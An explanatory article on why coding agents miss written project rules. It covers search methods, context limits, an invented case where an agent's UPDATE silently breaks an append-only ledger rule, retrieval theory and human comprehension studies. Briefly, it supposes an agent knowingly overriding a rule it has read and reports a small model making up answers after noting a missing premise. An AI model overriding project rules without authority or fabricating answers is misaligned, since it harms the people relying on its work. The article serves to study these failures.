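# Why coding agents miss constraints they never read

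## How a coding agent decides what to read, and how it can miss a rule

A coding agent is a language model that completes a task by repeatedly using tools to read, edit and run code. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent looks through the project's files, changes some of them, runs the tests and writes a short report of what it did. The software around the model, which supplies its tools, prompts and memory, is the scaffold, sometimes called a harness.

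Most software projects have constraints, which are rules about which changes are acceptable. Tests check some constraints, while others exist only as a sentence in a document, a comment in a source file or a habit of the team. An agent that has not read the relevant document or comment can break the rule, pass every test and report success.

### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle as OpenAI built it. The scaffold assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request to run a tool, for instance to list a directory. If it requests a tool, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model replies without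 requesting a tool. A typical repair would involve a few searches, some file reads, an edit or two and a test run, followed by a message reporting the work.

There is little more to it than that. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) examines the source code of the July 2026 versions of eleven agents. It prints the loop of the smallest, mini-SWE-agent, in about twenty lines. That agent's only tool is the command line.

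An agent's context is the text it has available when it decides what to do next. Context gathering is the series of searches and file reads that fills the context. Claude Code can open any file in a project, but a file doesn't affect the next step until a tool has put its text into the context. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* is therefore speaking loosely when it tells users that Claude "sees your whole project". An agent also couldn't read all of a large project into its context. Codex's source has about 1.1 million lines by Barbaste and colleagues' count. At roughly ten tokens a line (a token is a word or a piece of one), that is eleven million tokens, and the largest context window they mention, that of the Claude 4 models, holds one million.

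So either the user or the agent has to choose what to read. In Aider, the user chooses by adding files to the conversation. This is now the exception. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compared thirteen open-source agents and found that in nine of them, the model picks the tools and steers the exploration itself.

The model also decides when it has read enough. In most of these systems, it stops reading when it writes an edit instead of another search, and it finishes when it writes a final message instead of requesting another tool. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* says Claude ends a turn when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. A few scaffolds add a check before the model can finish. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, sends the model back to work if it has changed code without producing fresh evidence that the change works. But this only checks testing, so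 an agent can pass it with half the relevant files unread.

### Ways of finding text

Coding agents find code mainly by keyword search. The model supplies a word or pattern, and a program such as grep, or the faster ripgrep, returns the places where it occurs. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, the search tool in Claude Code returns only the paths of matching files by default, or the matching lines if the model requests them, so a comment just above a match doesn't appear until the model opens the file.

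Embedding search, also called semantic search, finds text by similarity of meaning. Software splits the code into chunks, turns each chunk into a vector (a list of numbers) so that chunks with similar meanings have vectors close together, and returns the chunks whose vectors are closest to the query's. Cursor, a company that used this method in its code editor until mid-2026, gave the example of a question about authentication that leads to session.ts, a file that doesn't contain the word "authentication".

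A repository map is an outline of the project that the scaffold computes and places in the prompt. According to Rombaut, Aider builds its map by extracting the names that each file defines and uses, ranking the files with PageRank, the algorithm Google devised for web pages, and adding entries from the top of the ranking until it reaches a fixed token limit. Because the map lists names, it leaves out warnings written in comments.

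Following imports means going from one file to the files it refers to. The agent can do this itself or through a language server, the program behind "go to definition" in a code editor. In Claude Code, the language-server tool is inactive until the user installs a plugin. *TypeScript Repository Indexing for Code Agent Retrieval* (2026) describes a more elaborate method, in which a parser builds an index of callers, callees and type definitions in advance.

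An agent may also stop searching too early. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) reports failures in which a grep-based agent found where a function was called but never reached the function itself. A richer index does not always help. In the same study, LocAgent, which navigates using a graph of the code, trailed a grep-first agent by 23.7 percentage points on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports.

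An agent doesn't need to search for rules files, because the scaffold loads them. These files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, contain a team's instructions for agents. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex joins every AGENTS.md from the project's root down to the working directory, while Mistral Vibe and OpenCode add a subfolder's rules file only when the agent reads something in that subfolder. In those two, the agent doesn't see the rules in a subfolder it never opens.

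Developers disagree about keyword search and embeddings. None of the eleven agents that Barbaste and colleagues examined searched code with embeddings. In the 2026 forum thread *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*, Cursor's staff said models had become so good with grep that the semantic index no longer helped meaningfully. A user objected that grep needs a seed word, and that guessing one takes extra turns and fails more often when a project names things inconsistently. GitHub, by contrast, added embedding search to its Copilot agent in March 2026. Its notice, *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026), reports that the agent finished 2% faster with no change in quality.

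*Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) reports a much larger difference. An agent with embedding search answered 65.2% of questions about repositories correctly, compared with 46.2% for one with keyword search. But the keyword searches ran in a subagent, a separate agent that returned only a condensed result, so the condensing may account for part of the difference.

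For a rule in an odd place, the choice of search method probably matters less than you would expect from these numbers, because the model has to write the query in both cases. An embedding search for "is it allowed to change ledger rows?" would very likely find a comment on that subject, however it was worded, but an agent with no reason to wonder about it will not run that search.

### An invented example

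The following case is invented, though each step in it is ordinary. A small company runs its invoicing on a web application with a PostgreSQL database. Four years ago a developer wrote the migration file that set up the accounts. (A migration is a script that changes the structure of a database; once it has run, people rarely open it again.) The file, db/migrations/0007_create_ledger.sql, reads:

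```sql
-- Append-only. Never change or delete a row; corrections are new rows.
CREATE TABLE ledger_entries (
  id          bigserial PRIMARY KEY,
  invoice_id  bigint NOT NULL,
  net_amount  numeric(12,2) NOT NULL,
  tax_amount  numeric(12,2) NOT NULL,
  posted_at   timestamptz NOT NULL DEFAULT now()
);
```

The rule exists because the company files a tax return from this table every month, and the rows behind a filed return must not change. The application accesses the table through an object model, the Python class LedgerEntry in billing/models.py, which lists the same columns but has no comment. The project's AGENTS.md covers code formatting and the command that runs the tests. The migration is a non-canonical location, a place where a reader would not expect to find a rule about correcting data.

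A developer now asks a coding agent to correct invoices 4101 to 4137, which went out with tax at 20% instead of 5%. Each of the 37 invoices has one ledger row.

The agent first searches for tax_amount and gets four paths: billing/models.py, billing/tax.py, tests/test_tax.py and the migration. It opens the first two. The model file gives it the table and column names, and tax.py shows how the application rounds. It then searches for ledger_entries, this time printing the matching lines, to see what else touches the table. One of the results is the second line of the migration, "CREATE TABLE ledger_entries (". The rule is in a comment on the line above, which the search doesn't print because that line doesn't contain the table's name.

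Following imports does not help either, since no Python file imports an SQL script. The agent reads the test file to see how the tests construct an invoice, and at that point it has everything the job seems to need. It writes a script around this statement:

```sql
UPDATE ledger_entries
SET tax_amount = round(net_amount * 0.05, 2)
WHERE invoice_id BETWEEN 4101 AND 4137;
```

The agent adds a test that runs the script on sample invoices. It runs the whole suite, which passes, and then runs the script on the live database. PostgreSQL returns "UPDATE 37", which matches the number of invoices in the task. The agent accurately reports that it has corrected the tax on 37 invoices.

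The tests pass because they check totals. On an invoice of 1,000.00 net, the agent's statement changes the tax from 200.00 to 50.00. The permitted correction would leave the 200.00 row alone and add a row with −150.00. Both give the invoice a total tax of 50.00, so a test that compares sums passes either way. The suite also builds an empty database for every run, so there are no past months or filed returns for the new figures to contradict.

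The scaffold's safeguards don't help here. Claude Code, for instance, checks that the agent has read a file before editing it, a rule Anthropic applies strictly to its older models and more loosely to newer ones. This agent had no need to edit the migration, so the check didn't require it to read the file. Claude Code also takes snapshots of files so that a user can undo changes, but Anthropic notes that they don't cover actions on databases.

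Five weeks later the accountant reconciles the ledger with that month's return. The 37 invoices total 48,200.00 net. The return shows 9,640.00 of tax on them, but the ledger shows 2,410.00, and no later row accounts for the difference of 7,230.00. Someone who knew about the script could work out the old amounts from the net ones, but the accountant doesn't know about it. Because the UPDATE left every posted_at date unchanged, the ledger looks as if it had always held the lower figures and somebody had filed a wrong return. The permitted correction would have added 37 rows bearing the date of the repair, and the accountant would have seen immediately why the figures differed.

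### Unknown unknowns and silent errors

When the agent wrote its UPDATE, the append-only rule was an unknown unknown, a relevant fact that the agent didn't know and didn't suspect it was missing. Here, an agent "suspects" a gap if anything it writes or does treats the matter as open. This test doesn't assume much about the agent's inner life.

A known unknown is a gap that the agent has noticed. If the developer had forgotten to mention the right tax rate, the agent could not have completed the line that multiplies by 0.05, so it would have had to look the rate up, ask or guess. Nothing in the UPDATE shows that the rule is missing, because the statement is complete and valid SQL without it. If billing/models.py had included a line such as "see migration 0007 before changing rows", the rule would have been a known unknown for an agent that noticed the line, because the agent would have known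 where to look for it.

The migration came up in both searches, and a careful engineer might have opened it. But the search results showed only that the file mentions the table, as the script that creates a table must. Nothing in the results suggested a rule about corrections, so the only reason to open the file would have been good habit.

The UPDATE was also a silent error, one that produces no failing test, error message or warning when the agent makes it. Silent errors and unknown unknowns often occur together, but either can occur alone. If the database had contained a trigger that rejects updates to this table, the agent still wouldn't have known the rule beforehand, but it would have learned it as soon as the UPDATE failed. An agent can also read a rule, misunderstand it and break it silently.

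### Four points at which a written rule can be lost

In the example, no tool output contained the comment, so the model had no chance to obey it. Benchmarks such as *ContextBench* (2026) measure how often agents miss files that their tasks require. An agent can also miss a rule in a file that it opens. When a file is too long, Claude Code's reading tool returns only the first page, with a notice that tells the agent there is more to read.

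A rule can also enter the context and drop out again. Suppose the agent had read the migration, including its comment, at the start of a long session and then worked on other things for two hours. When the context approaches its limit, many scaffolds have a model summarise the conversation and continue from the summary, a process called compaction. Seven of the eleven agents in Barbaste and colleagues' study do this at a set threshold. Anthropic warns users that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may be lost. If the summary keeps the column names but omits the comment, the rule is missing from the context, just as if the agent had never opened the file.

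Subagents create a borderline case. In Claude Code, the main agent receives only a subagent's final text, so a subagent may read the comment but leave it out of that text. It makes sense to class this as dropping because part of the system retrieved the rule, even though the model that writes the UPDATE never received it.

The model can misread the comment only if the comment is in its context when it writes the code. It might take "append-only" to describe what the application does in normal operation, and so not to cover a one-off repair. Further searching might not correct this mistake of interpretation.

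Finally, the agent may knowingly override the rule. In this case, the model's own text mentions that the table is append-only, but the UPDATE follows anyway, perhaps because the user asked for a correction and extra rows would clutter the accounts. A human with the authority might make the same decision. The agent in the example didn't decide to override the rule, because it had not read it.

An investigator can distinguish most of these failures using the trajectory, the full record of an agent's steps in one run. If the comment's text appears in no tool output, the agent never retrieved the rule. If the text appears early but is gone from the context by the time of the UPDATE, the agent retrieved the rule and then lost it. If the text is still in the context, the agent misread the rule, overrode it or paid it no attention. Only what the model wrote around the decision can help show which,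 and that judgement is much less certain than the others.

All of this assumes that somebody wrote the rule down. If the migration had no comment and only the accountant and one former developer knew the rule, the agent would run the same searches and write the same UPDATE, and the books would fail to balance in the same way. Its reading would not be to blame, because the rule was not there to read, but it could have asked. It could also have used general knowledge. Bookkeepers ordinarily correct a ledger with new entries, and a model that learned this from its training data may apply it to a table with "ledger" in its name, whether or not the project contains such a rule. So if an agent inserts new rows in the original example, that alone does not show that it found the comment.

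## Theory: why a search can miss what nothing points to

An agent that relies on searching learns of a rule only if at least one search returns the rule's text. Let p₁ be the chance that the first search does so, p₂ the chance for the second, and so on. If the searches are independent, meaning that the failure of one leaves the chances of the others unchanged, the probability that all n of them miss is

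P(miss) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If each search has a 30% chance of finding the rule, an agent that runs ten searches has about a 3% chance of missing it. With a 1% chance per search, the agent has about a 90% chance of missing the rule after ten searches, and it would need roughly 350 searches to bring that down to 3%.

Whether p is nearer 30% or 1% depends on cues. A cue is anything in the task, or in the text the agent has already read, that points to the rule, such as a shared name, an import or a remark like "see the migration". A warning inside the function that the agent has to edit needs no other cue, because the agent will open that file anyway. The only cue to the append-only comment in the old migration was the table's name.

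### Why ten searches are worth fewer than ten chances

The assumption of independence is wrong for coding agents. The same model writes every query, starting from the same task description and reusing words from earlier results. If the first query misses a rule because the rule's author used words that the model doesn't connect with the task, the second will probably miss it for the same reason.

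Suppose that half the rules in a project are easy to find, with a 59% chance per search, and half are hard, with a 1% chance. The average is still 30%. But after ten searches the agent has found almost all the easy rules and missed 90% of the hard ones, so it misses 45% overall, where the formula with a flat 30% gave 3%. Each failure also lowers the chance that the next search will succeed. For a rule picked at random, the first search has a 30% chance. If it fails, the rule is more likely to be a hard one, so the second search has only an 18% chance. After two failures, the third has about a 9% chance.

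Dependence between tries can also help. An agent that opened each of a project's 100 files once would be certain to reach the rule, whereas 100 independent tries, each with a 1% chance of reaching it, would miss it 37% of the time. A text can also lead the agent to another text that it mentions. Neither kind of dependence helps much when no other text mentions the rule and the project is too large to read in order.

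### Different words for the same thing

In a keyword search, p depends on whether the person who wrote the rule and the model that writes the query choose the same word. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) studied which words people spontaneously choose for objects in five areas of computer use. In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20. They add in the introduction (excerpted by Durusau on the blog *Another Word For It*) that no single word, however well chosen, covers more than a small share of people's attempts. They proposed storing many aliases for each object, which improved success rates by a factor of three to five.

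If each guess has a 20% chance of being right, ten independent guesses would all miss about one time in nine. The real failure rate is probably higher, because people try their best guess first and their later guesses are less likely to be right.

These were people in the 1980s, though, and a coding agent has advantages over them. It can copy the name of a table or function straight from the code, and it can put a dozen synonyms into one search pattern. The vocabulary problem applies mainly to rules in prose, which have no fixed name to copy. "Append-only", "immutable", "never edit in place" and "corrections are new rows" express roughly the same rule, but a search for any one of them won't match the others.

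### What embedding search can and cannot represent

Embedding search is supposed to make the choice of words matter less, and to a degree it does. But it has a limit of its own, which Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved. Suppose a system holds n documents and returns the k that score highest against the query. The score is usually the dot product of the two vectors, both of length 1, which is larger the closer they point in the same direction. Weller and colleagues asked how many dimensions d the vectors need if every possible set of k documents is to be the answer to some query, with a gap of at least 2γ between the lowest score inside the set and the highest outside it. They found

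d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n.

Each set needs its own query vector, and the query vectors for two different sets must lie at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around these vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. The large ball has (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ times the volume of a small one, so the system can return at most that many different sets.

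With γ at 0.1, a typical value, a system that could return any set of 1,000 documents from ten million would need at least 4,257 dimensions, while the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096. The minimum is much lower for a software project. To find a single rule among 10,000 chunks of code, the formula requires four dimensions, and to return any ten of those chunks, it requires 33. So the theorem doesn't explain why an agent would miss one comment.

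The experiments are more troubling than the theorem, because real models fell far short of what their number of dimensions allows. Weller and colleagues wrote 50,000 short documents, each listing things that one person likes, and ran 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X?", each with two correct documents. The best embedding models of 2025 struggled to get 20% of the correct documents into their top 100 results. On a version with only 46 documents, the best model put fewer than 60% of the correct documents in its top two. Vectors optimised directly on the answers solved that version in 12 dimensions, while the real models had 1,024 or more.

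BM25, a standard keyword-ranking method, scored almost perfectly on the full collection. But when the researchers replaced the words in the 46 documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", its score dropped by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for an embedding model from the Qwen3 family. The two methods miss different things, so it is reasonable to run both.

A task that depends on several scattered facts is even harder. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) used embeddings to search 609 news articles for the two to four facts needed to answer each question. The top ten results contained at least one of the needed facts for 82% of the questions and all of them for 19%. This was with one query per question, and an agent could run more. But an agent that has found one of three facts may stop searching because it already has something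 to work with.

### When to stop reading

Decision theorists have a standard way to judge whether more information is worth its cost. For an agent about to open another file, it is

value of reading on = p × L − c

where p is the chance that the file contains a rule that would change the work, L is the loss that the agent would avoid by finding it, and c is the cost of reading. If breaking the rule costs $5,000 and reading a file costs five cents, reading pays as long as p is above 1 in 100,000. With stakes like these, an agent that knew p would read almost everything.

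But the agent has to estimate p, and it can do so only from the possibilities it has in mind. Call each of these a hypothesis h, for example "this project may have a rule about rounding". The agent's estimate then becomes a sum over its hypotheses:

estimated value = Σ P(h) × q(h) × L(h) − c

Here P(h) is the probability that such a rule exists, q(h) is the chance that the next file reveals the rule if it exists, and L(h) is the loss. A rule the agent considers unlikely still adds to the sum. With a 1% chance of existing, a 10% chance of turning up in the next file and a $5,000 loss, it adds $5, a hundred times the cost of reading. A rule the agent has no hypothesis about has no term in the sum, so it adds nothing, however large the loss. The agent therefore makes the same estimate whether or not the project contains the rule, and it stops at the same point.

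Even an agent that did this calculation perfectly would stop searching too early if its list of hypotheses was incomplete. Nobody thinks that models actually do the calculation before they write an edit, and some agents stop too soon when they still have obvious leads to follow.

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a similar difficulty when a model has to list the members of a set. At each step the model either adds an item or stops, and it bases that choice on the items already listed, without having checked the candidates it left out. They gave models short lists of words and a simple condition, such as containing a double letter. The models judged words one at a time in one task and listed every qualifying word in another. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model they tested (3 to 72 billion parameters), scores rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging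 and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing, where 1 is perfect. Letting a model reason first can remove the gap, which shrank from 0.259 to 0.008 for GPT-5.1. This works because the model can check every word against the condition. An agent looking for "whatever rules apply here" has no condition as simple as a double letter, and most of the candidates are in files it hasn't opened.

An agent could add one more term to the sum, for "some rule I haven't thought of". Suppose one task in fifty has such a rule, in one of 400 unread files. The next file then has a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing one. If breaking the rule would lose $5,000, reading that file is worth 25 cents, so the agent should keep reading. If the loss would be $500, reading it is worth 2.5 cents, so the agent should stop, even though it will still break a rule in one task out of fifty. So missing a rule doesn't by itself prove that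 the agent stopped at the wrong time.

The agent may also fail to act on a term that is in the sum. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that frontier models do well on questions they can solve but often answer questions that lack essential information. In *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B explicitly noted the missing premise in nearly four out of five unanswerable questions, but still made up an answer to 42.7% of those. Ten training updates reduced that to 4.5%, so this failure looks fixable. The training did little that would help with a gap the model never noticed, since the paper's analysis found that the model could already recognise missing premises before training.

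### Estimating what nobody has found

The extra term needs a number, and statisticians have two well-known ways to estimate how much a search has left unseen.

The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised during the Second World War and I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the chance that the next observation is something new. It is the number of things seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If an agent's searches have turned up relevant rules 40 times, counting repeats, and four of the rules have appeared only once, the chance that the next sighting is of a new rule is about 4/40, or 10%. If a randomly chosen one of the 40 sightings had come last, it would have been new only if its rule had no other sighting, which is true of four of the 40.

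The estimate covers only further searches of the same kind. It is zero when every rule found has turned up at least twice, but the project may still contain rules the agent hasn't found. If those searches return a certain rule once in 10,000 tries, that rule hardly affects the chance that the next search finds something new, so an estimate near zero can be accurate even though the agent has missed the rule. A near-zero estimate is therefore a reason for the agent to change its method of searching, if it can think of another.

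The second method is capture–recapture. Biologists use it to count animals, and software engineers have used it to estimate how many bugs their inspectors missed. Suppose two agents explore the same project separately. The first finds 12 relevant items and the second finds 10, with six in common. The second agent found six of the first one's 12, or half. If it finds half of everything, its 10 items are half the total, so there must be 20:

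N = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the two have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different items, which leaves four unseen.

The calculation assumes that an item found by the first agent is no easier for the second to find than any other item. Suppose the project really has 30 relevant items, of which the first agent found 12 and the second found 10. If they had searched independently, they would have had about four in common (12 × 10 / 30), and the formula would have correctly given 12 × 10 / 4 = 30. But both agents start from the same task and the same names in the code, so they find the same easy items and have six in common. The estimate drops to 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the agents have found 16 items, so the estimate implies that four remain when there are 14.

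Two copies of the same model with the same prompt come close to the worst case. If both find the same 12 items, the estimate is 12 × 12 / 12 = 12, implying that nothing is left to find. The estimate can also be too high. If one agent reads only documents and the other only code, they may have just two items in common, and the formula gives 60. For someone deciding whether to keep looking, an overestimate is safer, so it makes sense to give the two agents different starting points and search tools, and preferably different models.

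### Does a long context window remove the problem?

An agent with a large enough context window could load the whole project and read the rule without searching for it. The largest projects still don't fit, but many small ones do.

Models are now very good at finding a fact when the question shares words with it. *LEAPS* (2026) reports that the leading commercial models score close to the maximum on most such tests with 512,000-token inputs.

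A rule in an unexpected place often shares no words with the task, and a benchmark called NoLiMa is the better test for this case. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which a long text contains the sentence "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the model must identify which character has been to Dresden. To do so, it has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. In October 2026, Banerjee and colleagues published results for newer models with texts of up to a million characters, or roughly 250,000 tokens. One of their texts includes the fact that Stuart has been vegan for years. The one-step question is who can't eat fish-based meals, and the two-step question is who can't eat brandade, which the model must know is made with fish.

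| Share correct | One step, 10,000 characters | One step, 1 million | Two steps, 10,000 characters | Two steps, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 100% | 69% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 88% | 100% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 38% |
| GLM-5.2 | 100% | 50% | 63% | 25% |

Each figure is based on 16 cases, so a single answer changes it by about six points. Still, GPT-5 missed only one two-step question at a million characters. It dates from 2025, so current models probably do at least as well. Small models do much worse on NoLiMa. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen3-4B's score fell from 30.6% at 4,000 tokens to 4.0% at 32,000.

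Banerjee and colleagues also tested embedding search on the same texts, dividing the million characters into 5,730 chunks. The search had to return 890 chunks, about a fifth of the text, to include the needed sentence for every two-step question. The reply is right, then, that when the text fits in the window, a strong model that reads all of it is much better than a search at connecting different words for the same thing.

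However, every NoLiMa case includes a question about the hidden fact. A developer who asks for a tax correction has not asked whether anyone may change ledger rows. The agent would have to search with a broader question, such as which project rules apply to the change, and answering it means finding every match among many similar-looking passages.

Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, tested both of these complications on lists of random words about 128,000 tokens long. The models had to find five consecutive words that met given spelling conditions. When the models were asked for every such sequence instead of any one, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 93% to 59%, although each list contained only one match. GPT-5.4's score fell only from 95% to 93%. Then the researchers altered words throughout the list so that many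 met one of the conditions, and no model scored above 7%.

That collapse overstates the problem for a coding agent. Most failures happened because the models ran out of the 16,000 tokens they had for reasoning and answering, and an agent with a command line could solve the puzzle with a short script. Near-matches also lowered scores far less when the researchers grouped them. In a related task about alphabetical order, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1% with the near-matches scattered through the list and 98% with them grouped near the answer. But a project's rules are usually scattered, and no script can pick out the comments that matter.

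A model could also notice that something is missing, such as a stated policy on corrections for a table of money, and go looking for it. Models have been weak at this. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 71.2% on average, and none scored above 40% on code changes from GitHub. Three of the models also did the reverse task, spotting inserted lines, and scored at least 86%. Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each word to the others, because a gap contains no text to attend to. Putting a marker at each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average.

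*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) suggests that the weakness persists, at least when models answer without reasoning first. Models checked clinical notes against transcripts of the consultations. Each flawed note was paired with a correct version, and the researchers measured how often the model scored the flawed one lower, with 0.5 equal to guessing. Across eight ways of asking, the models reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the note contained something false and 0.50 to 0.63 when it left something out.

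The most effective remedy was a prompt that made the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. With this prompt, the model caught 36.9% of the omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of correct notes. The best of the eight original designs caught 8.3% at a similar false-alarm rate. The improved prompt also let the model reason first, so the list may not account for all of the improvement.

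In both studies, the model was given the complete original. An agent with a command line could solve most of AbsenceBench by running diff, which compares two files. But a coding agent has no complete list of a project's rules to compare with what it has read. It can list the rules such projects usually have and check for each one. That would help it find a common rule, such as leaving posted ledger entries alone, but not a rule specific to the company.

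## Studies of human programmers who read only part of a program

Human programmers also work from the part of a project they have read, and researchers have studied this since the 1980s. The programs in these studies are mostly tiny by current standards, and the groups of participants are small. But several researchers had participants talk aloud as they worked, so the recordings sometimes show exactly where a wrong belief came from.

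### Delocalized plans

In *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, Letovsky and Soloway (1986) videotaped six professional programmers modifying a small personnel database program, about 300 lines of Fortran in 15 routines. The program could already delete a record, and the programmers had 90 minutes to let the user restore a record deleted earlier in the same session. Three of the six finished in time.

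Letovsky and Soloway use "plan" to mean a technique for carrying out an intention, such as adding up numbers in a loop. They call a plan delocalized when its lines are scattered through the program, and they argue that readers are less likely to recognise such a plan.

One programmer wrote the restore routine by adapting the delete routine, which had a line that adds one to a counter called NCHNGE. The documentation described the counter as the number of changes made to the database during the session. "Is restoring a record a change? I guess so," he said, and copied the line. The documentation didn't mention that the main routine writes the database to disk at the end of a session only if the counter isn't zero. He could have learned this from a single line in the main routine, but he was looking at a different routine. Restoring a record undoes a deletion, so it should subtract one from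 the counter. In his version, a user who deletes a record and then restores it leaves the counter at 2 instead of 0, and the program writes out a database that hasn't changed.

This was a silent error, since the records themselves come out right. But he noticed the question, asked it aloud and guessed the answer, so it was not an unknown unknown.

The same thing happened with a line in the delete routine that sets the variable IREC to zero. IREC holds the position of the current record, or zero if there is none. One programmer was confused by the line and traced the variable through the code until he found that the line stopped the search routine from reusing the deleted record in the next command. A more experienced programmer decided at once that the zero meant the record no longer existed. His explanation was plausible but wrong, and it led him to write a version that searched the database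 unnecessarily whenever a restore came straight after a deletion.

The program also contained a line that had no effect, and none of the programmers who studied that code in detail noticed. Letovsky and Soloway think readers assume every piece of code does something essential.

They believe programmers are most likely to trust an unchecked assumption when checking looks like a lot of work, the assumption is plausible and the matter seems unimportant. These correspond roughly to c, p and L in the formula for the value of reading on. Reading takes an agent very little effort, so by this account it should check more often than a person does, provided it notices that it is assuming something.

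### Reading the program first, or only as needed

In a second study from the same group, *Mental models and software maintenance*, Letovsky, Pinto and colleagues (1987) also videotaped experienced programmers enhancing a personnel database. The study first appeared in 1986, and later researchers usually cite it under the name of another of its authors, David Littman. Some of the programmers read systematically, tracing the flow of data through the whole program before changing it. Others read as needed, looking for the part they had to change and studying only that. The systematic readers made successful modifications and the as-needed readers failed.

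According to Wyrich (2023), in *Source Code Comprehension*, the researchers distinguished static knowledge, of what the parts of a program do, from causal knowledge, of how they interact when the program runs. The researchers' explanation is that as-needed readers did not gather causal knowledge, so they missed interactions between the part they changed and the rest of the program.

However, the programmers chose how to read, so the better programmers may simply have been the ones who read systematically. The program was also short enough to read in full. Koenemann and Robertson (1991), in *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension*, asked each of twelve experienced programmers to make one of four changes to a longer program, 636 lines of Pascal without comments. The researchers handed over one piece of code or documentation at a time, on request, so they had a complete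 list of what each person had read.

None of the twelve participants read systematically. On average they looked at a fifth of the procedures and functions, which held less than a third of the lines, and nobody looked at more than about half the code. They never saw even the names of another 24% of the procedures and functions. A quarter of the procedures were not opened by any participant. Most of these were simple utilities whose behavior a programmer could safely guess, such as one that returns the larger of two numbers, but some were complex and important.

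These programmers still did fairly well. They missed some interactions between distant parts of the program, but Koenemann and Robertson thought most of the mistakes would have become obvious if the participants had been able to run their code.

Karahasanović, Levine and Thomas later revisited the comparison in *Comprehension strategies and difficulties in maintaining object-oriented systems*, with 38 students and a larger program, a library system of 3,600 lines of Java. The students first had to remove every trace of ISBN numbers, then add borrowers' e-mail addresses. The researchers counted students as systematic if they tried to get an overview before making changes, a much weaker requirement than tracing all the data.

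| | Systematic (22 students) | As needed (16 students) |
|---|---|---|
| First task correct | 82% | 62% |
| Second task correct | 86% | 75% |
| Both tasks correct | 73% | 50% |
| Median time for both tasks | 112 minutes | 107 minutes |

For both tasks together, the difference is 16 of 22 students against 8 of 16. Groups this small could easily differ by that much by chance, and here too the students picked their own strategy. The result is in the same direction as the earlier one, but it is weak evidence.

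Several students who read only as needed said that their development tool's search functions made the documentation unnecessary. One searched for "ISBN" and commented out the places where it occurred, which is very close to how a coding agent uses grep. Getting an overview first did not guarantee a correct change. Fifteen students removed too much or too little of a statement that handled searches by title, author or ISBN, and eight of those 15 had read the program systematically.

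There is also some evidence against reading first. *An Empirical Investigation of Issues Relating to Software Immigrants* (Hutton, 2008) compared students who learned an unfamiliar system by altering its code with students who took a hands-off approach. Hutton found no difference in how well the two groups understood the system afterwards, and concluded that newcomers should start real maintenance work as soon as possible.

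### Seeing the right code without noticing it

*How Effective Developers Investigate Source Code* (Robillard, Coelho and Murphy, 2004) studied five developers changing jEdit, a text editor with about 65,000 lines of Java, because nobody can read a large program line by line before every change. jEdit regularly saves backup copies of unsaved files, and the developers had to add a checkbox that turns this off. They received two classes as starting points and eight test cases, and had an hour to study the code, then two hours to change it.

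Two developers produced good solutions in little more than half the time allowed for the change. One produced a workable but poor solution, and two failed. The two with good solutions searched the code to answer specific questions, wrote down which methods they intended to change, and mostly kept to that plan. The two who failed scrolled and guessed more.

The right place to switch the backups on and off was a method called propertiesChanged, which jEdit runs when its settings change. Of the two developers who failed, one never opened the method. The other scrolled through the file and paused with the method on the screen and the word "Autosave" visible, but gave no sign of noticing it. The remaining three found the method through a cross-reference search, which lists the places that use a given piece of code.

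From this, Robillard and colleagues propose that developers discover relevant code only if they are explicitly looking for it. One pause by one developer is weak evidence for this, and the two who failed were also the least experienced of the five. If they are right, skimming more files would not help a programmer much.

Unlike a developer, who can scroll past code without reading it, a coding agent receives everything a tool returns in its context, whether or not it was looking for it. The model may still ignore some of it. Agents already use the searches that worked for the successful developers, but those searches worked because propertiesChanged contains code connected with the backups. The comment in the ledger migration had no such connection for a cross-reference search to follow.

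### When comments and code disagree

None of these experiments concerned rules written in comments, but Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2007) studied such rules in *iComment: Bugs or Bad Comments?*. Their program, iComment, found comments that state a rule, for instance that the caller of a function must already hold a certain lock. A lock stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. iComment turned each comment into a rule that software could check, then looked for code that broke it.

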